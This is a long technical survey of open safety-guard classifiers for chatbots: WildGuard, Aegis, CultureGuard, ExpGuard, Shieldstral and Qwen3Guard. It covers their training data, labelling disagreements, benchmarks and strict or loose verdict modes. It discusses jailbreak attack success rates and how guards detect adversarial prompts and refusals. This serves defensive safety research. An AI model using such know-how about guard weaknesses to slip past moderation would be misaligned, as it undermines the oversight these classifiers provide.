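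Refusals need a separate verdict because a harmless reply can still be a bad one. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a developer can't use a guard that detects only harm to check whether a chatbot refuses too often. Rao and colleagues tried counting every "safe" verdict from Llama Guard 2 as a refusal and got an F1 of 64.1 (out of 100) on replies to XSTest prompts. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" scored 71.0, WildGuard 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1.

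On public tests, WildGuard performed about as well as GPT-4, averaging 86.1 to GPT-4's 84.6 on prompts and 82.4 to 82.0 on replies. Its largest lead over other open guards in classifying prompts was on jailbreaks. It scored 85.5 on the adversarial prompts in its own test set, compared with 74.5 for the next-best open guard and 46.1 for Llama Guard 2.

The team also used WildGuard to filter the prompts and replies of Tulu 2, an open chat model. Successful attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4% of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, while refusals rose from zero to 0.4% of 250 harmless prompts. Safety training Tulu 2 instead worked about as well, with 2.3% of attacks succeeding and 1.2% of harmless prompts refused. Using both the filter and safety training reduced successful attacks to 0.7%. The same method generated these jailbreaks and WildGuard's adversarial training data, so unfamiliar kinds of attack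 would probably succeed more often.

### Which data made the difference

Rao and colleagues retrained the guard with each source of data removed in turn, and also trained a separate model for each task.

| Average F1 | Prompts, public tests | Adversarial prompts, own test | Replies, public tests | Refusals, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, one model | 86.1 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| No synthetic adversarial data | 84.6 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.6 |
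| No synthetic plain data | 83.6 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| No real user messages | 83.9 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 88.6 |
| No annotator-written prompts | 83.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 | 88.4 |
| A separate model for each task | 87.0 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 87.1 |

Real user messages make up 2% of the data, but removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat, which also consists of real messages, from 70.8 to 60.5.

The paper concludes that training one model on all three tasks beats training separate models almost everywhere, but its results clearly support this only for reply harm, where the gain was 6.0 points. The paper's summary lists the separate prompt model at 86.0 on public tests, just below the joint model's 86.1, but the separate model's scores on the five tests average 87.0.

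The joint model may do better on replies because it can learn from more data. A model trained only to judge replies cannot use the 48,783 prompts that have none. Removing the annotator-written prompts, which also have no replies, lowered the joint model's score on reply harm by the same 6.0 points, so some of what a guard learns about harmful prompts evidently helps it recognise harmful replies.

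The choice of starting model mattered less than the data. Six models trained on WildGuard's data averaged between 85.9 and 87.0 on public prompts, and between 78.8 and 82.4 on replies. One of the six was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which Meta had used to build the first Llama Guard. The version trained on WildGuard's data averaged 86.0 on public prompts, against Llama Guard's 74.4. Both teams used SFT alone, so most of the nearly 12-point gap must come from the data.

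### Aegis, with human labels for whole conversations

To build the first version of Aegis, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*AEGIS*, 2024) took prompts from a public Anthropic data set, had a Mistral model write new replies, and asked 12 annotators to label the results. Annotators could mark unclear cases as "Needs Caution". The team then fine-tuned Llama Guard twice on 11,000 samples, once with "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe (the defensive version) and once with it counted as safe (the permissive version). The permissive guard had the higher F1 on OpenAI's moderation set (77 against 68), while the defensive guard had the higher F1 on Nvidia's own test (85 against 76). The two guards differ in policy, and either can score higher depending on whose labels the test uses.

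Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, enlarged the data to 34,248 samples, about half of them prompts alone and half prompts with a reply. They added prompts from three more public collections, including one of jailbreaks that circulated online. Mistral's model complied with many harmful requests, so they used Gemma 2 to write 5,200 refusals to balance the data.

The taxonomy has 12 core categories, including violence, threats, privacy and the sexual abuse of minors. If none fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the harm. The team sorted these descriptions into nine further categories, such as malware, manipulation and unauthorised advice. Listing the extra categories in the guard's prompt raised its average F1 on four tests from 78.7 to 80.3. Full descriptions of the core categories gave 79.3, but training took about five times as long as with their names alone.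 Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the starting model had already learned what the names meant.

At least three people labelled each conversation, but they gave one label to the whole exchange to keep the work manageable. If they called it safe, both the prompt and the reply counted as safe. If they called it unsafe, the prompt counted as unsafe, but the reply could still be safe, for example if someone asked how to send a bomb by post and the chatbot refused.

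Nvidia therefore had three language models vote on whether each reply in an unsafe conversation was safe. A guard trained with the conversation's label copied onto the reply had an F1 of 51 on WildGuard's test replies and 52 on XSTest's. Training with the models' votes instead raised the scores to at least 74 and 79.

Nvidia chose the three voting models, and the wording of their instructions, by how well their answers correlated with WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. Because of WildGuard's licence, Nvidia didn't use it to label the replies. WildGuard was trained on labels from GPT-4, so those labels probably influenced Aegis 2.0 indirectly.

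The guard itself is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in its chat version, fine-tuned with LoRA. What LoRA adds to a weight matrix $W$ is the scaled product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. Nvidia used $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each pass through the data took about 15 minutes on eight GPUs, and three or four passes were enough.

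Before this training, the same Llama model averaged 73.8 on the four tests when the team prompted it with the taxonomy. SFT on about 30,000 samples raised its average by seven points to 80.8, compared with 76.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 82.8 for WildGuard.

The ranking of the guards depends heavily on who wrote the test:

| F1 on prompts | WildGuard's test | Aegis 2.0's test | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|---|
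| WildGuard | 88.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 guard | 82.1 | 86.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

WildGuard and the Aegis guard each win on their own developers' test, and Llama Guard 3 beats both on OpenAI's.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained a version of the guard on 1,080 extra dialogues in which a chatbot must stay on a given topic, such as booking an eye test. These dialogues train a model to apply instructions it hasn't seen before, though they have little to do with harm. The extra data raised F1 on four categories that appeared only at test time, including medical advice (from 89.5 to 94.1) and financial advice (from 72.2 to 74.8).

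### Why a ranking can't replace a label

Llama Guard, WildGuard and both versions of Aegis took prompts from Anthropic's preference data set, in which annotators marked which of two replies to the same prompt they preferred. The guards' developers gave the prompts new labels and did not use the annotators' preferences for training.

A ranking doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. The preferred reply may be the less harmful of two harmful ones, or the clearer of two harmless ones. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO has the same limitation, because it depends only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the first reply a probability of 0.88 of being preferred, and so do rewards of −1 and −3. A guard has to find the point at which a reply becomes unsafe, and no number of such comparisons can determine it.

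Developers can sometimes turn labels into rankings. WildGuard's data contain both a refusal and a compliant reply for thousands of harmful prompts, so a developer could use these pairs to train a chatbot to refuse such prompts. Preference optimisation for a guard would instead need pairs of the guard's own outputs, with one output better than the other.

### Disagreement among annotators

Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading, because people who guess will agree some of the time. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

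$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of judgements that agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance. If harmful and harmless answers are equally common, $P_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 means two annotators agree about 78% of the time. Nvidia reports agreement of about 74% for both versions of Aegis, not corrected for chance.

For WildGuard, the task on which people agreed least was also the hardest for GPT-4 and for the guard:

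| | Kappa among annotators | GPT-4's agreement with the majority | WildGuard's F1 on its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 0.55 | 92% | 88.9 |
| Reply harm | 0.50 | 82% | 75.4 |
| Refusal | 0.72 | 95% | 88.6 |

The F1 for reply harm is low partly because only about one in six replies in the test set is harmful. A guard is also unlikely to match a majority vote closely when the voters disagree this much.

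*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the whole exchange when the instructions mention only the reply. The policy may be vague, as when a ban on offensive language leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur. Or annotators may hold different values. A majority vote does not show which of these caused a disagreement. Better annotator training helps with misunderstandings and a clearer policy helps with vagueness, but neither settles a conflict of values.

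They instead fit a small, readable model to each annotator's past labels. The model shows which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead that annotator to call a text unsafe. These models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. The method needs no extra work from annotators, but it needs a record of who gave each label, which is lost when a data set keeps only majority votes.

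Small decisions about how to label unclear cases can also change how a guard behaves. In Aegis 2.0, "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled samples (13%), and Nvidia counted them all as safe. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) reuses the Aegis prompts but counts tied votes as unsafe.

### Inherited errors and shared data

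If GPT-4's 82% agreement on reply harm held for all of WildGuard's prompt-reply pairs, about 6,800 of them would have a label that most annotators would reject. Some of these disagreements would be the annotators' mistakes. Consistent labelling errors do more damage than random ones, which partly cancel out over many examples. If GPT-4 always labels a certain kind of harmful advice as harmless, SFT trains the guard to do the same, and a test labelled by GPT-4 would count that as correct.

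Rao and colleagues avoided this by having people label their test. They then ran GPT-4 on it and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This catches human slips but misses mistakes that people and GPT-4 share. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that only 72.5% of new human labels for a set of difficult prompts from WildGuard's data matched the originals.

Reusing the data spreads such errors to other guards. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's data, and GLiGuard was also trained on WildGuard's data. The same collections are also used as tests. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* evaluates its guard on Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, another open safety data set. Scores can be inflated when training and test data come from the same source. WildGuard's training data included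 3,099 prompts from the training half of the first Aegis set, and when Rao and colleagues removed all annotator-written prompts, F1 on the Aegis test fell from 89.4 to 79.4.

Running two guards together also helps less when they share training data. If each misses 10% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they learned the same mistakes from the same labels, close to 10% could get past both.

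### More languages

Aegis 2.0 is mostly in English. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a set of 386,661 samples in nine languages, without new human labels. A language model first identified the samples tied to a specific culture. A second model adapted these to each target culture while they were still in English, so that a request for jokes about Jews became, for India, one about Sikhs. Google Translate then translated all the samples.

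In the last stage, filtering, the team translated each sample back into English and dropped it if the Aegis 2.0 guard now gave it a different label. Another model scored the quality of the translation. The team also added 10,000 synthetic English jailbreaks, with replies, and translated them.

| Training data | Average F1 on eight multilingual tests |
|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, English only | 64.2 |
| With translation | 81.7 |
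| With cultural adaptation as well | 82.8 |
| With jailbreaks as well | 83.1 |
| With quality filtering as well | 84.2 |

Translation accounted for most of the improvement, and cultural adaptation added about one point. The selection rules may partly explain the small gain from adaptation. The team kept an adapted sample only if a panel of four models, two of which were earlier guards, gave it the same label as the original. This removes errors, but it also removes requests that really are more or less harmful in another culture, which would be the most useful training examples for a culturally aware guard.

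The resulting guard needs training in only a few languages to generalise. Its average F1 on prompts across 17 languages rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. Nvidia's model card, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), gives a Hindi example in which a user asks for an AK-47 for self-defence and the chatbot declines. The guard labels the request unsafe and the reply safe. The original Aegis annotators had not been asked to make this distinction.

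### Specialist fields

Some harmful requests look harmless to people outside the relevant profession. In finance, a "haircut" is the amount a lender takes off an asset's value to allow for its risk, so a request for ways to obscure high haircuts may be a request for help with fraud. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. These prompts made up about 20,000 of the guard's 56,653 training samples. The rest came from general sources, including Aegis 2.0.

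Three models from different companies labelled each item, writing out their reasons first. The team kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. Co-authors who work at a bank then checked the finance part of the test set, and their labels agreed with the models' with a kappa of 0.89 on prompts and 0.98 on replies. Both figures are probably too high, because they were correcting labels they could already see. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal parts.

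On this test, ExpGuard's F1 was 93.3 on prompts and 92.7 on replies, against 84.4 and 77.4 for WildGuard. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist data from training, the score on prompts fell to 85.3, close to WildGuard's, but the score on replies fell only to 92.0. The specialist data therefore explain most of the lead on prompts and almost none of the lead on replies. One possible reason the lead on replies remained is that the training and test replies came from the same pipeline, in which one model wrote the compliant answers and another the refusals, so the guard could partly rely on their style.

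Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on every outcome of an event with different bookmakers. According to the paper's own explanation, this isn't always illegal, though many betting sites forbid it.

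## Shieldstral, a 2026 guard built with supervised fine-tuning alone

A developer training one guard on both WildGuard's data and Aegis 2.0 has to reconcile two taxonomies whose categories differ in name and boundaries. The French company Mistral AI avoided this problem in Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters that it released in August 2026. Shieldstral reads one yes/no question about one text or image and answers with one token, so its output has no categories. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe turning many public data sets into such questions, adding generated ones, and training the guard by SFT, with no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning of its own.

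### A yes/no question about a document

Each input begins with a fixed message that tells the model to judge whether a document meets the requirements and to answer only "yes" or "no". Three fields follow. The instruction sets the context and the level of strictness. The query is a single question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The document is a prompt, a reply, a prompt with its reply, or an image with or without text. Changing the query to "Does the assistant refuse to answer the user's request?" turns the same guard into a refusal detector. WildGuard has a separate line of output for this task.

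Shieldstral's format closely resembles that of Qwen3-Reranker, a model that judges whether a document is relevant to a search query (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). Qwen3-Reranker also reads an instruction, a query and a document, and learns by SFT to answer "yes" or "no". The fixed message that Qwen publishes for its reranker differs from Mistral's by one word.

Shieldstral's score is calculated in the same way as Llama Guard's, but with "yes" and "no" in place of "unsafe" and "safe", $s = e^{z_{\text{yes}}}/(e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}})$. Suppose the document is a threat to burn down a house. If the query is about physical violence and the logits are 2.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is $12.2/(12.2+1.6)$, or 0.88. If the query is about kidnapping and the logits are 0.4 and 3.0, the score is $1.5/(1.5+20.1)$, or 0.07. The score is the probability of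 "yes", so a high score means harm only when the question is whether the content is harmful. For some training questions, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", a high score means the content is safe.

Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* calls the score calibrated, but Calvi and colleagues report only results at a threshold of 0.5, with no calibration error.

The model card, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends one query per policy. A service with 14 rules would need 14 passes to identify which ones a text breaks. The model has to reprocess the document on each pass, because the document comes after the question and the model processes text from left to right. Listing all the categories in the instruction and asking "Is this content unsafe?" takes less compute, but gives one overall verdict.

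### How public data sets became questions

The training set has about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text data sets, 4.4 million from generated text and 4.5 million with images. For each public data set, the team hand-designed a procedure that translates the original labels into questions with yes/no answers. A language model paraphrased the instructions in many ways, and the questions and conversation layout also vary, so that the guard doesn't depend on one wording.

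The instructions also record how strict each data set is. Adversarial jailbreaks get a strict instruction, general safety and hate speech data a moderate one, and data about the quality of replies a lenient one. Data sets can disagree about whether a borderline text is harmful, which would otherwise give the guard contradictory targets for the same input. Because the instruction is part of the input, both labels can be right. Shieldstral is meant to switch between strict and permissive behaviour when the instruction changes, whereas Nvidia had trained two versions of the first Aegis guard, one strict and one permissive.

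It isn't clear how well the strictness instructions work. Their strictness depends on the data set, so in training, strict instructions mostly appear with jailbreaks and lenient ones with ordinary replies. The guard could learn to associate the word "strict" with a kind of text instead of a lower threshold for flagging. None of the paper's ablations, which compare versions of the guard with and without a given component, changes the strictness while keeping the text fixed.

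Each harmful text appears with several questions. If a text promotes violence against children, the answer is "yes" to "Is this message unsafe?" and to questions about violence in general and violence towards children. The answer is "no" to questions about harms the text doesn't contain, or about violence towards some other group. These are contrastive examples, because the text stays the same while the question and the answer change. Llama Guard's developers did something similar when they removed the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe".

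Any text avoids far more categories than it violates, so this method produces too many "no" answers. The team compensated by repeating each "yes" example with fresh paraphrases. Each of the 45.2 million examples is therefore a text paired with a question, and there must be far fewer distinct texts.

Contrastive questions also make labelling errors more likely. If annotators marked a text as hate speech without considering whether it was also a threat, the "no" to a question about threats may be wrong. Calvi and colleagues had an open language model check the labels, both for harm in general and for each category, and dropped the examples where it disagreed. This removes many mistakes, but probably also some difficult texts that the annotators judged correctly.

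### Rewriting safe text into one harm and not its neighbour

Public data sets rarely separate closely related harms. To make finer distinctions, the team merged 11 existing taxonomies into a tree with 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories, then had a language model rewrite safe texts. Each request gave the model a safe text, a target category and a neighbouring category from the same part of the tree. The model returned a question about each of the two categories and an unsafe version of the text that fits the target but not the neighbour.

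In one of the paper's examples, the rewritten text encourages someone to wait until the people in a building are asleep and then set it on fire. The answer is "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence and "no" when it is about the neighbouring category. Because the text is the same in both examples, the guard can't get both right from alarming words alone and has to use the question. A text in a narrow category also belongs to the broader categories above it, so the team added a "yes" example for each of those without another call to the language model.

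A language model can't rewrite images, so the team varied the questions asked about them instead. The images came from the few available collections of harmful images and from general data sets of ordinary photographs. A language model wrote about 2,000 phrasings of the questions, covering 14 kinds of visual harm, and about 30% of them asked whether the image was safe. A second model, which scores how well an image fits a question, then filtered out likely errors. Its thresholds were looser for real violations, which were scarce, than for harmless images.

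### Training and merging

Mistral started from the pretrained version of Ministral 3, its small language model that also accepts images, and trained it with the ordinary SFT loss on the single output token. The team used LoRA after comparing it with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. On the Aegis 2.0 validation set, F1 was 87.1 with LoRA and 87.8 with full fine-tuning. On a set of finely divided harm categories, it was 84.4 with LoRA and 83.9 with full fine-tuning. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they don't justify the extra compute that full fine-tuning needs.

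The team trained two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One learned from the public data alone and the other from the public and generated data together. The released guard is a weighted mixture of three sets of weights:

- 60% from the checkpoint trained on public and generated data
- 30% from the checkpoint trained on public data alone
- 10% from Ministral 3 Instruct, the chat version of the starting model

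Merging requires no further training, and the result is one model of the same size, so it costs nothing extra to run. The method is spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), for which *Querit-Reranker* (2026), a report on another search model, gives the formula

$$w = \frac{u\,\sin((1-t)\varphi) + v\,\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are corresponding weights from the two checkpoints, treated as vectors, $\varphi$ is the angle between them, $t$ is the share given to the second, and $w$ is the merged result. If the vectors have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, an even SLERP merge multiplies each by 0.577 and keeps the length, while a plain average multiplies each by 0.5 and makes the result 13% shorter. Checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model usually differ by a much smaller angle, so SLERP and a weighted average give nearly the same result. On eight search-ranking tasks,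 *Querit-Reranker* reports an average score of 61.44 for SLERP and 60.94 for a weighted average, though the two merges used slightly different mixing weights.

SLERP combines two checkpoints at a time, so merging three takes two steps. One way to get Mistral's merge weights is to merge the two guard checkpoints with $t = 1/3$, which gives a ratio of 60 to 30, and then merge in the chat model with $t = 0.1$.

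The description of Shieldstral as a guard without preference optimisation needs qualifying, because a tenth of the final mixture comes from a chat model that had preference training. According to *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the chat model went through SFT and then a form of DPO in which a reward model ranked pairs of the model's own newly generated replies. This preference training concerned chat, not safety verdicts. Adding the chat model to the checkpoint with generated data raised F1 by 0.3 points on Aegis 2.0 and by 0.2 on the fine-grained categories. Adding it to the public-data checkpoint made no difference on Aegis 2.0 but raised F1 by 4.2 points on the fine-grained categories. Calvi and colleagues credit the chat model's ability to follow instructions, which could come from its SFT stage as easily as from its preference stage.

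### What each step added

The main ablation measures how well the guard handles categories from a taxonomy that it didn't see in training. In each test, the guard must decide whether a text matches a particular category, and many of the texts that don't match describe a similar harm.

| Checkpoint | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-matching texts answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
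| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | about 8% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | about 50% |
| Merge of three checkpoints | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | about 13% |

The last column doesn't appear in the paper but follows from the precision, the recall and the share of matching texts, which is a little over 60%.

The starting model's F1 of zero means only that it answered "no" every time. Because so many of the texts match, a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77, well above the 61.1 of the checkpoint trained on public data. That checkpoint was usually right when it answered "yes", but it missed more than half of the matches.

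Calvi and colleagues emphasise the gain of 23.3 points from the generated data. Nearly all of it came from higher recall, but with many false positives. The generated examples were supposed to teach the guard to separate neighbouring harms, yet the checkpoint trained on them answered "yes" to about half of the texts that didn't match the question. The average of the shares of right answers on matching and non-matching texts was roughly 69% with public data, 72% with generated data added and 86% after the merge, so by this measure most of the improvement came from merging.

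One guard checkpoint answered "yes" too rarely and the other too often, so part of that improvement may just come from mixing the two, which shifted the scores to where a threshold of 0.5 works well. Raising the second checkpoint's threshold might have achieved some of the same gain. The paper gives results at only one threshold, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from ranking texts better and how much from a better cut-off.

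The same language models generated this validation set and the synthetic training data, so the set may also favour checkpoints trained on generated text. On the Aegis 2.0 validation set, whose texts have a different origin, training on the generated data lowered F1 from 88.5 to 87.1, and the merge raised it to 88.0.

### How the finished guard compares

Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9 on text benchmarks, the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard that reasons from a written policy before giving its verdict. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* lists 84.0 for Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters and 69.1 for Llama Guard 4. Figures from Mistral AI's model card show large differences between Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on individual tests.

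| F1 | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI's set, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| WildGuard's test, replies | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 |

Part of Shieldstral's large lead on Aegis 2.0 probably comes from familiarity with that data set's labelling, since Mistral compared its merges on the validation split. Shieldstral trails by a wide margin on RTP-LX because it is weak in less common languages. On Indonesian prompts from the two multilingual benchmarks, its F1 was 55.5, compared with 78.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and its own 91.4 in English.

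Mistral says Shieldstral matches models up to seven times its size, which is true if size means total parameters. However, according to OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token and fits on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, the same memory figure Mistral gives for Shieldstral. Shieldstral's practical saving comes mainly from writing one token instead of a long reasoning trace.

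On three benchmarks with images, Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8, and the next-best guard, OmniGuard, averaged 77.6. Shieldstral led on two of them, but on the third, made by LlavaGuard's developers, it scored 72.0 and LlavaGuard scored 81.4.

Mistral designed its own test of how well Shieldstral adapts to new policies. The test has 52 narrow categories, each with one fixed question, grouped into 12 broad classes. For each question, a language model wrote pairs of texts, one that fits the category and one that fits only a neighbouring category, and another model checked them. Neither model produced the training data. None of the narrow categories exactly matches a training category, although 10 of the 12 broad classes have a rough counterpart in the training data.

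Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the highest F1 on this test, 94.1. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, which also wrote out its reasoning here, scored 91.8, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. The test should suit Shieldstral, because its short questions and rewritten texts are much like those in Shieldstral's training data. Coming within three points of the best reasoning guard is therefore less impressive than it would be on an independent test. Guards with a fixed taxonomy are bound to do badly on this test, since they also flag the neighbouring harm.

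The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. Shieldstral scored 92.2 on espionage and 95.3 on terrorism, but only 74.4 on "state security", the group that contains them both. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b similarly scored 90.1 on hate speech and 94.5 on discrimination, but only 65.0 on "group attacks". A service that writes its own questions would probably do better to name specific acts than broad themes. The test doesn't cover long policies with exceptions and definitions, which many services have and which don't fit easily into one question.

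### Contrastive questions and preference pairs

Contrastive questions teach a guard in partly the same way that preference pairs teach a general-purpose model. A preference pair contains two replies to the same request, so the model can learn what makes one reply better. With contrastive questions, the guard sees the same text under two different questions and can learn which details are relevant to which rule. In both cases, what the two examples share can't explain why their targets differ.

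DPO only compares two outputs, while Shieldstral's SFT loss is calculated separately for each question, against a correct answer. Suppose the guard gives the burning-house text a score of 0.9 for physical violence and 0.7 for kidnapping. The order is right, so a loss that only compared the two scores would be fairly low. But at a threshold of 0.5, the guard would answer "yes" to both, when the correct answer on kidnapping is "no". The SFT loss is 0.11 for the first answer and 1.20 for the second, so training pushes the second score down. Contrastive labels can therefore teach a guard the boundary between "yes" and "no".

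However, preference optimisation can use the model's own outputs, whereas Mistral fixed its contrastive data before training began. The data target confusions the team expected between neighbouring categories, whether or not the guard made them. Training on the guard's own mistakes would require running it, collecting its wrong answers and training again. Contrastive questions also can't improve explanations, because Shieldstral doesn't write any.

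When a guard explains its verdict, later training has more output to improve. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on 10,939 examples of AI agents' behaviour under policies with up to 100 rules. Their contrastive examples change either the policy or the behaviour, and the target output contains an explanation and a list of every broken rule. After SFT, they added a form of reinforcement learning that scores whole responses against each other and gives some tokens more weight than others.

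## Qwen3Guard, with three grades of verdict and checks on each token

Services differ in how strict they want a guard to be. Alibaba's Qwen team addressed this by adding a third verdict to Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, whereas Nvidia had trained two guards for Aegis. Qwen3Guard answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and each service decides how to treat "controversial" content.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does. Qwen3Guard-Stream judges a reply token by token while the general-purpose model is still writing it. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and cover 119 languages and dialects. Qwen seems to have released no successor in 2026. *PGuard* (2026) and *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), both from November, still use Qwen3Guard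 as a baseline.

### Reading the middle label strictly or loosely

"Unsafe" means that content is harmful in most settings. "Controversial" means that whether it is harmful depends on context, or that services would disagree about it. A service counts controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Suppose a service checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 break its rules, and the guard labels them like this:

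| | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 900 harmless messages | 9 | 45 | 846 |

Switching from loose to strict mode raises the guard's recall from 70% to 90%, but also raises its false positive rate from 1% to 6%. F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.74, so loose mode looks slightly better. But a service for children might consider 40 of the 45 controversial messages in the bottom row harmful. With the same verdicts, F1 would then be 0.92 in strict mode and 0.64 in loose mode.

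The better mode also changes from one public benchmark to the next. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen on English prompts:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard's test | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average, with two further benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated this guard's average of 90.0 by using the score from its better mode on each benchmark. In either mode alone, it scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen, an earlier guard with a single setting and an average of 87.0. The higher figure is still somewhat informative because a service can pick the mode that suits its policy, but the other guards in the comparison didn't offer that choice. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing thresholds separately for each benchmark raised their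 guard's average F1 by about three points, which is close to the gain from choosing modes here.

The lead on English replies is more solid. The 8-billion-parameter guard averages 83.6 in strict mode alone, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the older guards.

Using the wrong mode can greatly lower F1. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the same guard's average F1 over 30 less common languages was 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. In the multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard built on Qwen3, loose mode scored 87.1 and strict mode 78.9. A service would have to label a sample of its own traffic to know which mode works better for it.

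### The data and the search for controversial examples

Qwen3Guard-Gen was trained on 1.19 million examples, 41% of them prompts and 59% replies. Chinese makes up 27% of the data and English 22%. The team used language models to write many of the prompts, often in similarly worded pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Models with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team got those from pretrained models without it. The team also collected the written reasoning of several models, because operators may want to check that too.

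Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. On a human-labelled validation set, the votes reached an F1 above 0.9. Machine translation extended the data to 15 more languages.

Few of these examples had a controversial label. The team found more by training models that disagreed with each other:

1. It split the data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A it trained a strict model and a loose one, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
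3. Both models labelled half B. Where their verdicts conflicted, the example became controversial.
4. The team then swapped the halves, so that no model labelled an example from its own training data.

The method relies on a guard becoming more permissive when its training data contain more safe examples. But the report says that the strict models had extra safe examples, so its two descriptions are probably swapped.

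Disagreement between two models only roughly indicates disagreement between people. An example near the models' decision boundary might be contentious, but it might also be badly written or in a language the models handle poorly. The volunteers' ratings for Bielik Guard measured more directly how many readers object to a text, but collecting seven ratings for each of 1.19 million texts would not be feasible.

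In the final step, label distillation, the team split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct labelling errors. For the 4-billion-parameter guard, this raised average F1 by 0.5 points on both prompts and replies in strict mode, and by 1.1 points on prompts and 0.8 on replies in loose mode. The guard itself was trained only with ordinary SFT, starting from Qwen3 chat models, and the more elaborate stages changed only the labels.

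In an ablation on the same guard before distillation, a version with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels averaged 85.8 on the seven prompt benchmarks. With the "controversial" label added, the average was 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, however, loose mode scored 80.9 and the two-label version 71.1. The third label therefore made the guard easier to adjust without making it more accurate overall. Moving the threshold on the two-label guard's score might have had much the same effect, but the report doesn't include that test.

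### How the streaming version judges each token

Many chatbots show a reply as they generate it. A guard that waits for the full reply either delays it or gives a verdict after the user has read it. Running Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly on a growing reply takes a lot of compute. For a reply of 1,024 tokens, checking after every 32 tokens requires 32 passes and about 16,900 tokens of input, about 16 times the length of the reply.

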